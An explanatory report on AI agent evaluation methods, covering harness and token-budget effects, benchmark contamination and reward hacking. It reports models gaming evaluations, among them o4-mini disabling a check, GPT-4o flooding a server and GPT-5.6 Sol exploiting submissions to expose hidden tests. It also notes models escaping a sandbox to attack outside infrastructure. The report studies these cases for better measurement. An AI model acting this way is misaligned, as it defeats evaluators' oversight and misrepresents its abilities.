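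Some published harness effects are probably noise. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing one harness setting moved GPT-4o's score by 27 points on 15 customer-service tasks, but single-run noise on the same tasks was about 13 points. Liu and Han's inexpensive remedy is to report a rerun of the same setup next to every harness difference.

### More tokens for each attempt

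An evaluator can give an agent more computation by letting each attempt run longer or by allowing more attempts. A longer attempt gives the agent room to explore, notice mistakes and fix them.

OpenAI reports that raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59% in UK AISI's tests on simulated networks, and that performance was still rising at 100 million. Results at larger budgets can be less certain because they may rest on fewer samples. On its chart for "The Last Ones", AISI marks 10 million tokens as the point beyond which sample sizes fall.

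AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that success on shorter hacking tasks rises roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of roughly 5 points for each of the four to five doublings. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. To reach 50 million, AISI had to add compaction to its harness, and it says it cannot precisely separate the harness's contribution from the model's.

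AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that, across 289 cyber and software tasks, the fewest tokens used in a successful run rose with the time a skilled human would need for the task. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed "The Last Ones" using fewer than 30 million tokens, and an expert would need about 20 hours for it. With 2.5 million tokens, the most capable models in the study were estimated to succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks about 2 hours long. With 50 million tokens, that length rose to 14 hours.

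The token budget also affects how fast models appear to improve, because newer models make better use of a large budget. For models released over the preceding year, the trend in hacking ability was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A government that tracked only the smaller budget would underestimate how fast hacking ability was growing for attackers who could afford the larger one.

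More tokens don't help on every task. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model AISI tested levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. Yet even in software, when METR raised Opus 4.5's budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens, the model's estimated time horizon barely changed. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, the median failed run produced 1.6 to 2 times as much output as the median successful one, so many failures came from agents that had worked for a long time without finding the answer.

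Scores at several budgets are far more informative than a score at one. If the score has stopped rising by the largest budget tested, a larger budget of the same kind probably won't change the conclusion. If it is still rising, the evaluation shows only what the model can do at that level of spending.

### More attempts, and what a success costs

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success, the quantity behind pass@k, is therefore

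1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

On average it takes 1/*p* attempts to get a success. If an attempt costs *c*, the expected cost per success is

*c*/*p*

If each attempt costs $50 and has a 5% chance of success, twenty attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success, and a success costs $1,000 on average. A 95% chance requires a budget for 59 attempts, or $2,950. Even with a 5% success rate, the average cost is small for a criminal group that expects to earn far more from a break-in.

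The number of attempts matters as much as the rule for combining them. In OpenAI's published tests of GPT-5.5, the model passes a cyber range if it succeeds at least once in 16 trials. A model with a 5% chance of solving a scenario on each trial would have a 56% chance of passing. In the same tests, OpenAI reports pass@12 for hacking challenges and the single-attempt success rate for a benchmark of known web vulnerabilities, where it wanted to measure consistency.

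The formula fails when attempts aren't independent, and the most common reason is that tasks differ in difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the mixed third, its average success rate is 50%. Putting that average into the formula predicts a 99.9% success rate after ten attempts, but the true figure is about 67%, because more attempts don't help on the tasks the model always fails.

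AISI's expert-level hacking tasks show the same pattern. GPT-5.4 solved 52.4% on a single attempt. If all the tasks were equally hard, that rate would imply 97.6% after five attempts, but the actual score was 71.4%. For GPT-5.5, the single-attempt score was 66.7%, the predicted five-attempt score was 99.6% and the actual score was 90.5%. These scores have margins of error of 13 to 20 points, but the direction is expected, because applying the formula to an average success rate overstates the benefit of repeated attempts whenever success rates vary across tasks.

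The cost formula has the same weakness. Suppose the 5% average comes from two equally common kinds of task, one that the model solves 10% of the time and one that it never solves. The chance that at least one of twenty attempts at a randomly chosen task succeeds is then 44% instead of 64%. A success costs $500 on the first kind of task, and more spending never produces one on the second.

Attempts can also affect one another. A failed attack may alert a defender, who then blocks the next one, or an agent may leave notes that help its successor. The formula also assumes that someone can recognise a success. An attacker who gets into a server knows it at once, but a person with twenty candidate designs for a chemical process may have no easy way to tell which works.

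Irregular, which ran its own version of AISI's budget experiment, proposes cost per success as a guide to how long each attempt should run. Cost per success is high at very low budgets because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again as extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success may be too small for the hardest tasks. In AISI's illustration, attempts capped at 2 million tokens use at most 40 million tokens per success, compared with up to 167 million for attempts capped at 50 million. But no number of 2-million-token attempts would solve a task that takes 30 million tokens.

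### One harness for every model, or one for each

Evaluators disagree about whether to run all models in the same harness or to give each the one that suits it best. One argument for a shared harness is that score differences are easier to attribute to the model when only the model changes. Tuning a harness for each model takes skill and time, and an evaluator will rarely spend equal amounts on every model. Developers also differ in how much advice they offer. OpenAI gives evaluators specific guidance on getting the best performance from its models, so a tuned comparison with a model whose developer offers none would partly measure the effect of that guidance.

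The case for tuning is that no harness is neutral. CORE-Agent was the same for every model, yet with it Opus 4.5 achieved only about half of what it could do. Companies increasingly train models to work with their own harnesses, and a serious attacker would use whichever harness works best. The blog post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the recent gain in practical ability came from Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. It also argues that METR's measurements missed this gain because METR ran models in a harness that was "almost certainly worse".

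METR normally uses one of two general harnesses, ReAct or Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop of action and result. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before every action, others propose actions, and others rate the proposals. METR compared these harnesses with the developers' own products and found no significant difference for either model tested. When METR resampled the results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples for Opus 4.5, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5% for GPT-5. The commercial products may have shown no advantage because they are designed for use with a human at the keyboard. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although no user was present. Both models are now about a year old, so the result may not apply to current ones.

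Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, show why a larger set of tasks can't settle the matter. They measure how reliably a benchmark ranks models on a scale from 0 to 1. With *t* tasks and *h* harnesses, the reliability is

*M* / (*M* + *T*/*t* + *H*/*h* + *E*/(*th*))

Here *M* is the variance from lasting differences between models, *T* the variance from models being good at different tasks, *H* the variance from models suiting different harnesses, and *E* the remaining noise. Adding tasks shrinks *T*/*t* and *E*/(*th*) but leaves *H*/*h* unchanged. If *H* is as large as *M*, a test's reliability cannot exceed 0.5 with one harness or 0.75 with three.

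Across 22 benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues found reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking fixed combinations of model and harness, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking the models themselves. Even an unlimited supply of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by less than 0.1. Each of the nine benchmarks from HAL had results from only two or three harnesses.

The best way to compare models is to choose several harnesses in advance and run every model in each. This keeps most of the fairness of a shared setup and makes it much less likely that one bad pairing of model and harness decides the ranking. A tuned harness is better for measuring how dangerous a model could be, and a shared one is then useful mainly for checking that the tuning helped. An evaluator who can run only one harness should present the result as a ranking of systems, each made up of a model and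 the harness.

### Codex as a minimum

OpenAI asks anyone who tests the capabilities of its models to run them at least once in Codex, as a "common floor". It also suggests the open-source version, Codex CLI, as a shared harness for comparing coding agents from different companies. OpenAI sells the models under test, and its Codex product also gains standing if evaluators treat it as the standard.

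OpenAI replies that users are likely to run its models in Codex, so a test through a bare connection to the model would describe something few people use. This is a good answer for the first proposal, which sets only a minimum. Evaluators can still try other harnesses, and if they report the best result, an extra run in Codex can only raise the estimate of what the model can do. But METR's GPT-5 result gives no reason to assume that Codex elicits more capability than a general harness, and testing only in Codex could understate the capabilities of a model that OpenAI would like to release with fewer restrictions.

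The reply supports the second proposal much less, because users of Claude or Gemini have no particular reason to run those models in Codex. A model can score poorly in a rival's harness, as GPT-6.1 Sol did in Claude Code, but it doesn't always gain much from its own developer's harness. Liu and Han found that Claude Opus 5.5 had at most a small advantage in Claude Code. Codex's open code is a benefit, since anyone can inspect the prompts and repeat the test. An evaluator who uses Codex CLI to compare companies' models should add at least one harness that none of those companies makes. The evaluator should also name the version of each harness, because popular harnesses ship more than two releases a day, according to a study that Liu and Han cite.

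### A change of setup, announced and re-tested

Evaluators eventually have to change their setups, because software ages and tasks become too easy for newer models. In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its time-horizon setup with Time Horizon 1.1, moving from Vivaria, its own evaluation software, to AISI's Inspect. At the same time, it expanded the task set from 170 to 228 tasks and doubled the number that take a human eight hours or more.

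METR announced both changes and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. It left out the rest because they were no longer available, needed large changes to the harness, or had been too far behind the frontier to affect the trend. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and the estimate for one early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%.

It is hard to tell which of two simultaneous changes affected the results, so METR also ran five models on the old tasks in both systems.

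| Model | Time horizon in Vivaria (minutes) | Time horizon in Inspect (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

When METR compared results task by task, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria than in Inspect, which METR takes as evidence that both models were somewhat sensitive to the harness and its prompts. The larger gap for Sonnet 4.5 was not significant. On the new tasks, o3 no longer did better in Vivaria, with a time horizon of 116 minutes there and 119 in Inspect. METR concluded that most of the changes came from the new tasks and random variation, and a relatively small share from the move to Inspect.

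The revision also shortened the estimated doubling time of the horizon for models since 2023, from 165 days to 131. Anyone who plotted a new score on the old chart would have mixed a change in the test with a change in the models. The January figures are now out of date too, because METR's correction of a modelling mistake in March 2026 lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

### Tuning on some tasks and reporting on others

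Choosing a harness by its score can inflate the reported result. Suppose an evaluator tries ten versions of a prompt on 40 tasks, and each version has a true success rate of 50%. Some will score higher than others by chance, and the best of the ten will score about 62% on average, 12 points above its true success rate.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls this one of the most common and most consequential mistakes in elicitation. To avoid it, the guide recommends splitting the items, as described earlier, into non-overlapping groups for exploring, tuning and final reporting. In the example, the winning prompt would score about 50% on the untouched items, and the 12 points would disappear. The guide also recommends that evaluators record every setting they tried, including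 those they dropped, so that others can judge whether the final test was fair.

The guide's suggested proportions would work badly for many agent benchmarks. Cybench has 40 tasks, so a reported set of 20–30% would contain only 8 to 12, and a score of 50% on ten tasks has a standard error of about 16 points. The guide calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of items usually matters more. Agent evaluations are formally outside its scope, though it says many of its practices apply to them.

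METR uses a small development set to choose a harness and fix spurious failures, then runs six attempts per task on a separate, larger test set. Keeping the development set small leaves more tasks for the reported score but provides less evidence about which harness is best.

Either kind of split can fail if tasks on opposite sides differ only in their details, because tuning on one is almost the same as tuning on the other. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which tests whether choosing a harness for each model beats choosing one for all, keeps tasks that share a grading template on the same side of the split. A hacking benchmark with several challenges built on the same flaw would need to keep those challenges together too.

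## Contamination

Keeping the reported tasks separate from the tuning tasks protects a score from the evaluator's own choices, but it doesn't help if the model already has the answers. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) counts a score as contaminated when information about the answer reaches the model by a route other than the capability the evaluator claims to measure. Whether a behaviour is contamination therefore depends on what the test is meant to measure. Looking up a drug interaction online is part of the task in a test of web research, but in a test of medical reasoning it lets the agent answer without doing the reasoning.

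Training on similar material is a harder case. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 discloses that the company trained the model on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation then tested it on private tasks, where it scored 94%. The score is fair evidence that the model can solve puzzles of this kind, but the training makes it weaker evidence that the model can reason about unfamiliar patterns, which is what the foundation designed the puzzles to measure.

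### Five routes to an answer

Angulo and colleagues divide contamination into five types, ordered so that the usual remedy for each type fails against the next. The table illustrates all five with the same test question: which gene causes this patient's rare disease, given the symptoms and the research published so far?

| Type | How the answer reaches the model | Usual remedy | What the remedy misses |
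|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The question and its answer are in the training data | Keep the test private and remove copies from training data | The case report behind the question is public anyway |
| Derivative | The case report, which names the gene, is in the training data | Track sources, and write questions that no single source answers | Researchers may identify the gene after someone writes the question |
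| Temporal | The model's training data include that later discovery | Use only questions still unresolved at the model's training cutoff | A new question can follow a familiar pattern |
| Distributional | The training data contain so many similar questions that the model can match the pattern without weighing the evidence | Test altered versions, or generate fresh questions | An agent can look up the answer to a fresh question too |
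| Acquired | The agent finds the answer during the test, online or in a leftover file | Cut network access, clean the test environment and read the transcripts | Isolation can fail |

The list classifies contamination by whether the information arrived in training or during the test. It then divides information that arrived in training by whether it was about the question itself, the source behind it, a later event that settled it, or the general kind of question. The categories are hard to apply from outside, and two coders who used them on a set of published documents often disagreed about when acquired contamination was possible.

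Angulo and colleagues separate direct from derivative contamination by asking whether keeping the test private would have prevented the leak. A paraphrase or translation of a test question counts as direct, because it could only have come from the question. Paraphrases get past filters that look for matching text. In an experiment Angulo and colleagues cite, training on rephrased questions raised a 13-billion-parameter model's performance to GPT-4's level.

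Distributional contamination occurs when a model learns the template for a type of problem, even though no particular answer has leaked. Models that do well on newly written word problems often fail when someone changes the names and numbers or adds an irrelevant clause, which suggests that they had learned the template. The original score may be accurate for problems that fit the template, but it measures something narrower than mathematical reasoning.

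Acquired contamination has three levels: the answer is in the test environment, it is on the open web, or the agent has to break through a barrier to reach it. In July 2026, models escaped their sandbox during a cyber evaluation and attacked outside infrastructure, so evaluators can't assume that isolation will hold.

### How much a private test set helps

Angulo and colleagues' central claim is that a private test set deals only with direct contamination. This is correct if "deals with" means "rules out". Hiding a question does not hide the case report it came from, the later discovery, or the thousands of similar questions in the training data. It also does not stop an agent with web access from finding the case report during the test.

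A private test set does reduce acquired and distributional contamination, though. An agent can't download an answer key that nobody has posted, which removes the easiest form of acquired contamination. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recommends private test sets partly for this reason. ISED points out that developers can use published questions to generate synthetic training data, which is one way distributional contamination arises. Withholding most of the test makes this harder.

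Using a private test set may expose it to direct contamination. To test a closed model, the evaluator normally has to send the questions to the developer's servers, and they stay out of later training data only if the developer chooses to leave them out. Angulo and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets by testing closed models through web interfaces. A report that calls a test set private should also state whether the evaluator has already run it on the developer's earlier models, and on what terms.

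### Detection

The oldest method is to search the training data for long runs of words that also appear in the test. Outsiders can only approximate this for a closed model. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) used a search engine and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, to look for the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks. It found between 1% and 47% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. Models did significantly better on the exposed questions in two benchmarks, but exposure made little difference in a third, so an overlap rate does not measure how much contamination inflates scores. The method also misses paraphrases and data that developers bought or commissioned privately.

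A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that a benchmark's creators put in its files so that developers can find those files and leave them out of training. It works only if every copy keeps the string and every developer filters for it. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, a Scale AI study, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) found that people had re-uploaded two well-known benchmarks with the strings removed. A model that can recite a canary string was almost certainly trained on a file containing it, but a model that can't may have been trained on a stripped copy.

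Withheld questions can serve as a control. ISED suggests publishing part of a benchmark and comparing a model's scores on the published and withheld parts. If the evaluator splits the questions at random, a higher score on the published part is evidence of direct contamination. The comparison needs many withheld questions. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions, and a model scores 80% on the published ones and 72% on the withheld ones. With 100 questions withheld, the 8-point gap has a margin of error of nearly 10 points and could easily be due to chance. With 250 withheld, the margin falls to about 7 points.

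ISED expects the withheld part to provide at least one uncontaminated score, but this holds only for direct contamination. If the sources behind all 500 questions were in the training data, both scores would be inflated and the gap between them would be zero.

Altered questions can reveal some of what that comparison misses. Angulo and colleagues advise evaluators to decide before scoring which changes, such as new names or numbers, leave the tested skill intact, and then to report scores on the original and altered versions with intervals. A clear drop suggests that the model relied on familiar wording or a familiar template, but it doesn't show which, and the altered questions may be harder. An unchanged score is only weak evidence against contamination, because a model that learned the underlying fact from a case report could still answer correctly when the patient's name is changed.

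Each of these methods can turn up evidence of contamination, but none can show that a score is free of it.

### "Unknown" as an answer

A thorough text search for benchmark questions requires the training data, which only the developer has for a closed model. Public descriptions of the data are too broad to show whether it includes a given benchmark. Anthropic's system card, for example, lists public web pages up to May 2025, data from third parties, contractors and consenting users, and data the company generated itself. Any of these could contain a benchmark question. Outsiders also can't confirm the cutoff date, which the developer reports itself.

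Developers are also uncertain whether contamination has affected their models' scores. Anthropic describes decontamination as "not an exact science" and says contamination may have inflated Opus 4.6's score of 99.8% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school students.

The reporting form that Angulo and colleagues propose lets an evaluator mark each type of contamination as controlled, not controlled, unknown or not applicable. An evaluator who writes "unknown" should add a reason: nobody outside the developer could verify it, the evaluator could have checked but didn't, or the evaluator knows but can't disclose it. Without the "unknown" option, an honest evaluator who couldn't give another answer would have to leave a blank, and readers couldn't tell whether the evaluator had considered the problem.

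The reason for an "unknown" matters because some types of contamination are much easier to check for than others. Evaluators can alter questions and read transcripts without the developer's help, so "unknown" for distributional or acquired contamination usually means that they didn't check. For the other three types, it often means that only the developer could answer, so readers know to ask the developer for a statement.

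An evaluator could abuse the entry by marking everything "unknown". The software that accompanies the form accepts such a record but flags it as weak. The software cannot detect a false claim of control, and even careful people overclaim. One of the form's worked examples marks acquired contamination as "controlled" because the network was off and someone had reviewed the transcripts. Under the form's rules, the entry should be "unknown" because nobody had monitored the boundary of the test environment from outside.

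### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by selecting 500 tasks from an older benchmark, and developers used it as a standard measure of coding ability for about a year and a half. Each task gives the model a real bug report from an open-source Python project and the code from before the bug was fixed. The model has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see. The projects, bug reports and original fixes are all public. Brand and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, rate the benchmark's contamination risk as high.

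In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. Engineers had audited only the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. These flawed tasks, about 82 in total, make up 16% of the full benchmark.

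The faulty tests increased the advantage a model gets from contamination. Many of them required details missing from the bug report, such as a particular function name. A model that has memorized the original fix can pass such a test, but one that has never seen it will usually fail, even if it reasons well. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new parameter called "edit_only", and the model's reasoning included the approximate version, 4.1, in which the software had introduced it. If memorization explained all 31 successes, it added 6.2 points to the model's score, slightly more than the 6 points by which the best published score had risen in the previous six months.

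OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. It gave GPT-5 the solutions and 15 turns to try different ways of getting each model to recite them. A second model graded how much the answers revealed, and another checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't given the solution away. All three models reproduced fixes or task descriptions for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only the task's ID.

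The recitations prove exposure, and OpenAI's conclusion that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure is plausible. But OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model could recite or how much exposure raised its score. It is also unclear from the recitations whether the models learned the fixes from copies of the benchmark or from the projects themselves. If they learned them from the projects, a private version of the same benchmark would have had the same problem.

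OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because the same probing found fewer and milder cases of contamination there and no model reproduced a complete fix from memory. OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken.

### Answers found during the test

Han and colleagues measured how often search agents come across the answers to the questions they are working on. In mid-2025 they ran three of Perplexity's agents on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, and on two other benchmarks. They counted a question as contaminated if the agent retrieved a page from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, and the page's address included the benchmark's name. By this measure, 3.4% of HLE questions were contaminated for each agent. The rates on the other two benchmarks were about 1% and between 2% and 4%.

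*Search-Time Data Contamination* reports that when the agents were run again with Hugging Face blocked, accuracy fell by about 15% on the contaminated questions only. CAISI's *Background*, an introduction to its work on cheating, leaves out this condition and describes a fall of about 15% in the models' performance. If the 15% is read as percentage points, a fall of that size on 3.4% of the questions lowers the whole HLE score by about half a point, or roughly 13 questions out of 2,500. A later version of the paper's abstract mentions the drop without giving the figure.

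Blocking access to Hugging Face was a better test than comparing contaminated questions with clean ones, because the two groups may differ in difficulty. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the agents did no better on contaminated questions than on the rest, but one agent's accuracy on the contaminated questions fell when it could no longer reach the site.

Leaks probably raised scores by more than half a point in total, since Han and colleagues looked for only one website. When they limited the agents to pages published before each benchmark's release, scores on HLE and one other benchmark fell, which suggests that later copies and discussions of the questions had helped. The evidence is indirect, because the date filter could miss undated pages.

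Wang and colleagues ran a broader test on six medical benchmarks, mostly with an open agent called Tongyi Deep Research. On MedMCQA, which draws on Indian medical entrance exams, the agent opened a page containing the answer for 507 of 2,089 questions. It got about 95% of those right and 85% of the others. Its overall score of 87% was therefore about 2 points higher than its score on questions where it found no leaked answer.

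The headline figure, inflation of up to 4% on 149 questions from HLE, is less secure. It matches the gap between the agent's full score, 24.8%, and its score on questions where no search result had a suspicious address, 20.8%. But a suspicious address is a poor sign that an agent benefited. On two of the six benchmarks, agents did worse on the flagged questions than on the rest. The agent retrieved an explicit answer for only three of the 149 questions, which added at most 2 points to its score.

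### Copying the answer or fooling the scorer

Contamination and gaming the scorer both produce passes that the model didn't earn. Hamin and Edelman treat them as two kinds of cheating in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*. Angulo and colleagues distinguish them by whether the agent's action changed what it knew about the answer or how the scorer would treat an answer it already had.

An agent that finds a bug fix in a project's version history is a borderline case. The history records every change to the code, so unless the evaluator trims it, it includes the fix that the agent is supposed to write. The company Datacurve found this flaw in SWE-bench Pro, according to ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026). Most models ignored the extra history, but Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 used it in more than 12% of the runs that Datacurve reviewed.

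An agent that copies a bug fix from later changes in the repository's version history has gained knowledge of the answer, which makes this contamination. Even a perfect scorer would pass the copied code, because it does fix the bug. Programmers often consult version history, so the evaluator should delete the later changes and leave the rest.

CAISI found a clear case of a model gaming the scorer without contamination. OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug that caused an internal check to fail, and it disabled the check instead. It had learned nothing about the correct fix, so removing leaked solutions from the environment would not have prevented this, but a more thorough scorer would have caught it.

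Some cases are harder to classify. CAISI saw Claude Opus 4 search a project's history and find a later change to the tests for the bug it was fixing, but not the fix itself. This is contamination if the change revealed part of the answer, so evaluators need a rule for partial clues. An agent might also read the hidden tests and write code that returns only the values they check. The agent has seen information it shouldn't have, but its code doesn't work and passes only because the tests are too narrow. The evaluator should record both problems because they need separate fixes.

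The earlier definition of reward hacking would include the copied fix. That does no harm if the report counts the two kinds of case separately, as Hamin and Edelman do in their lower-bound estimates, which are all below 5% of attempts. Neither label implies that the model knew it was breaking a rule. CAISI argues that the validity of a score depends on whether the solution violated the evaluator's intent.

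### A record for each score

Angulo and colleagues regard the four types of contamination that arise in training as a relationship between a benchmark and a body of training data, which can be assessed once, when the benchmark is released. Such an assessment remains valid for every run of the same model, but not for later models, because each new model brings new training data and a benchmark that was clean for one model may be contaminated for its successor.

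Acquired contamination can differ between two runs of the same model on the same benchmark. It depends on whether the evaluator left the network on, what the search tool could reach and what the agent happened to try. CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified with internet access so that agents could install the software they needed. In two attempts, o3 used the connection to read a newer version of the project that already contained the bug fix. CAISI found no such successes among the other models it checked. The benchmark's creators could not have guaranteed in advance that this wouldn't happen.

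Wang and colleagues found even larger differences between commercial agents on the same 100 medical exam questions. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of them, Step Deep Research for 9 and Valyu Deep Research for none. Valyu appears to search curated sources such as PubMed, a database of medical papers. On a different benchmark, built from PubMed articles, its leak rate was 78%.

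A high leak rate can inflate a score only slightly. Gemini got 99% of the 100 questions right with web search and 97% without it, so the leaks can't have added much. A report should give the number of leaks and, where possible, the score with the leaked sources blocked.

For each score, Angulo and colleagues want evaluators to record whether the agent had network access, how they cleaned the environment, whether anyone reviewed the transcripts, and whether anything outside the environment monitored its boundary. Telling the agent not to look for answers does not count as a control, because it works only if the agent obeys.

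Transcript review is the most practical of these checks, since evaluators already have the transcripts. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes having language models search transcripts for a list of known shortcuts for each benchmark. People confirmed the cases of successful cheating that CAISI reported. Such tools miss some cases. On one benchmark, Wang and colleagues' automated judge caught 83% of the leaks that human reviewers had identified and raised no false alarms. If an evaluator's judge performed the same way and found 10 leaks, the true number would probably be about 12.

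Better detection can also change a score after publication. A month after releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran an improved detector on its results for BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. In the multi-agent version of the test, the detector found 11 answers that the agents had reached in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaked sources and reran those questions. The agents still got 8 of the 11 right, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. For the single-agent version, Anthropic marked the 3 newly flagged answers wrong without a rerun. If it had done the same with the 11, the multi-agent score would have fallen by about 0.9 points instead of 0.24.

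## Reward hacking

When agents find leaked answers, the evaluator can often block the leak and rerun the questions, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.6. Other shortcuts are harder to correct, such as crashing a server the agent was supposed to break into, or getting the scorer to reveal its hidden tests. How the evaluator counts such runs can determine the result, and counting them requires a definition of reward hacking. AISI, CAISI and METR each have one, and all three call the behaviour cheating.

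### Three definitions of cheating

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as doing something out of scope or explicitly disallowed to reach a goal by a shortcut that the task was not meant to permit. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI, focus on measurement. They say a model cheats if it exploits a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how the evaluator built it, and so solves the task in a way that undermines the result. METR (2026) covers improving a score by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or by using strategies that the task disallows.

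The definitions differ on cases where the written rules don't match what the evaluator wanted. CAISI encountered such a case with CVE-Bench, in which an agent has to exploit a known vulnerability in a server. The scorer checks only for an effect, such as the server becoming unresponsive. In one task, OpenAI's GPT-4o was supposed to write a request that would send the server into an infinite loop. According to CAISI, the model instead sent an endless stream of random data until the server stopped responding, and the scorer recorded a success.

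CAISI had not told the models that they had to use the specified vulnerability. Flooding the server was therefore cheating by CAISI's definition, but arguably not by AISI's, since the server was the target and no rule forbade flooding it. METR's definition would cover the flooding only if a scorer that accepts any crash counts as a bug.

The same instructions were also too strict in one respect. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains that they forbade models to look up any additional information about the vulnerability, although CAISI thought it reasonable to download the target's source code, as human researchers often do. An agent that did so would have broken a rule without invalidating the measurement.

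| What the agent does | AISI | CAISI | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floods the server when no rule forbids it | Arguably not cheating | Cheating | Depends on what counts as a bug |
| Downloads source code despite an overly broad rule | Probably cheating | Not cheating | Cheating, if it helps |
| Breaks a rule to look for the answer, finds nothing and fails | Cheating | Not cheating | Not cheating |

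The last row follows from the wording, because CAISI's definition requires the model to solve the task and METR's requires better performance. In practice, both organizations also look for failed attempts.

CAISI has since rewritten the rules to let models download the source code and to warn them that causing the required effect without exploiting the vulnerability will count as a failure. Under these rules, the three definitions agree on the first two cases. A reader therefore needs the task rules as well as the definition to interpret an evaluator's cheating rate. METR believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions influences how often models cheat, so the rules may also affect the rate itself.

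### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, using the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks and the ReAct harness. METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested in that harness. In one task, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

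METR's standard method marks such attempts as failures. This time it also calculated the time horizon in two other ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not stated |

The middle estimate's upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, so the estimate barely limits how capable the model might be. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

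METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, and that it would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this judgment on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but it depends much less on METR's own test than a reader would expect of an independent evaluation.

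OpenAI's GPT-5.4 appears to have caused a milder version of the same problem. According to Smith, METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 5.7 hours when cheating counted as failure and 13 hours when it counted as success. Both figures need some caution because Smith's article, on the website gentic.news, is labelled "AI-generated" and wrongly describes the time horizon as the length of time a model can work on its own.

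### Why the estimate moves so far

METR does not observe a time horizon directly. It gives each task a length *t*, the time a skilled human needs, and records whether the model passes or fails. It then fits a curve in which the probability of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(log *h* − log *t*)))

When a task's length equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The parameter *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR fits *h* and *β* to the model's results. Many tasks belong to families of similar tasks, so METR gives each task in a family of *n* a weight of 1/√*n* to keep large families from dominating the fit.

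A simplified version with invented numbers shows how sensitive *h* can be. Suppose that

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(3.5 − *b* log₂ *t*)))

with *t* in hours. The probability is one half when *b* log₂ *t* equals 3.5, so the horizon is 2^(3.5/*b*) hours. The table compares a steep curve with a shallow one.

| Task length | Success with *b* = 1 | Success with *b* = 0.43 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 97% | 97% |
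| 4 hours | 82% | 93% |
| 8 hours | 62% | 90% |
| 16 hours | 38% | 86% |
| 30 hours | 20% | 80% |
| **50% time horizon** | **11 hours** | **about 280 hours** |

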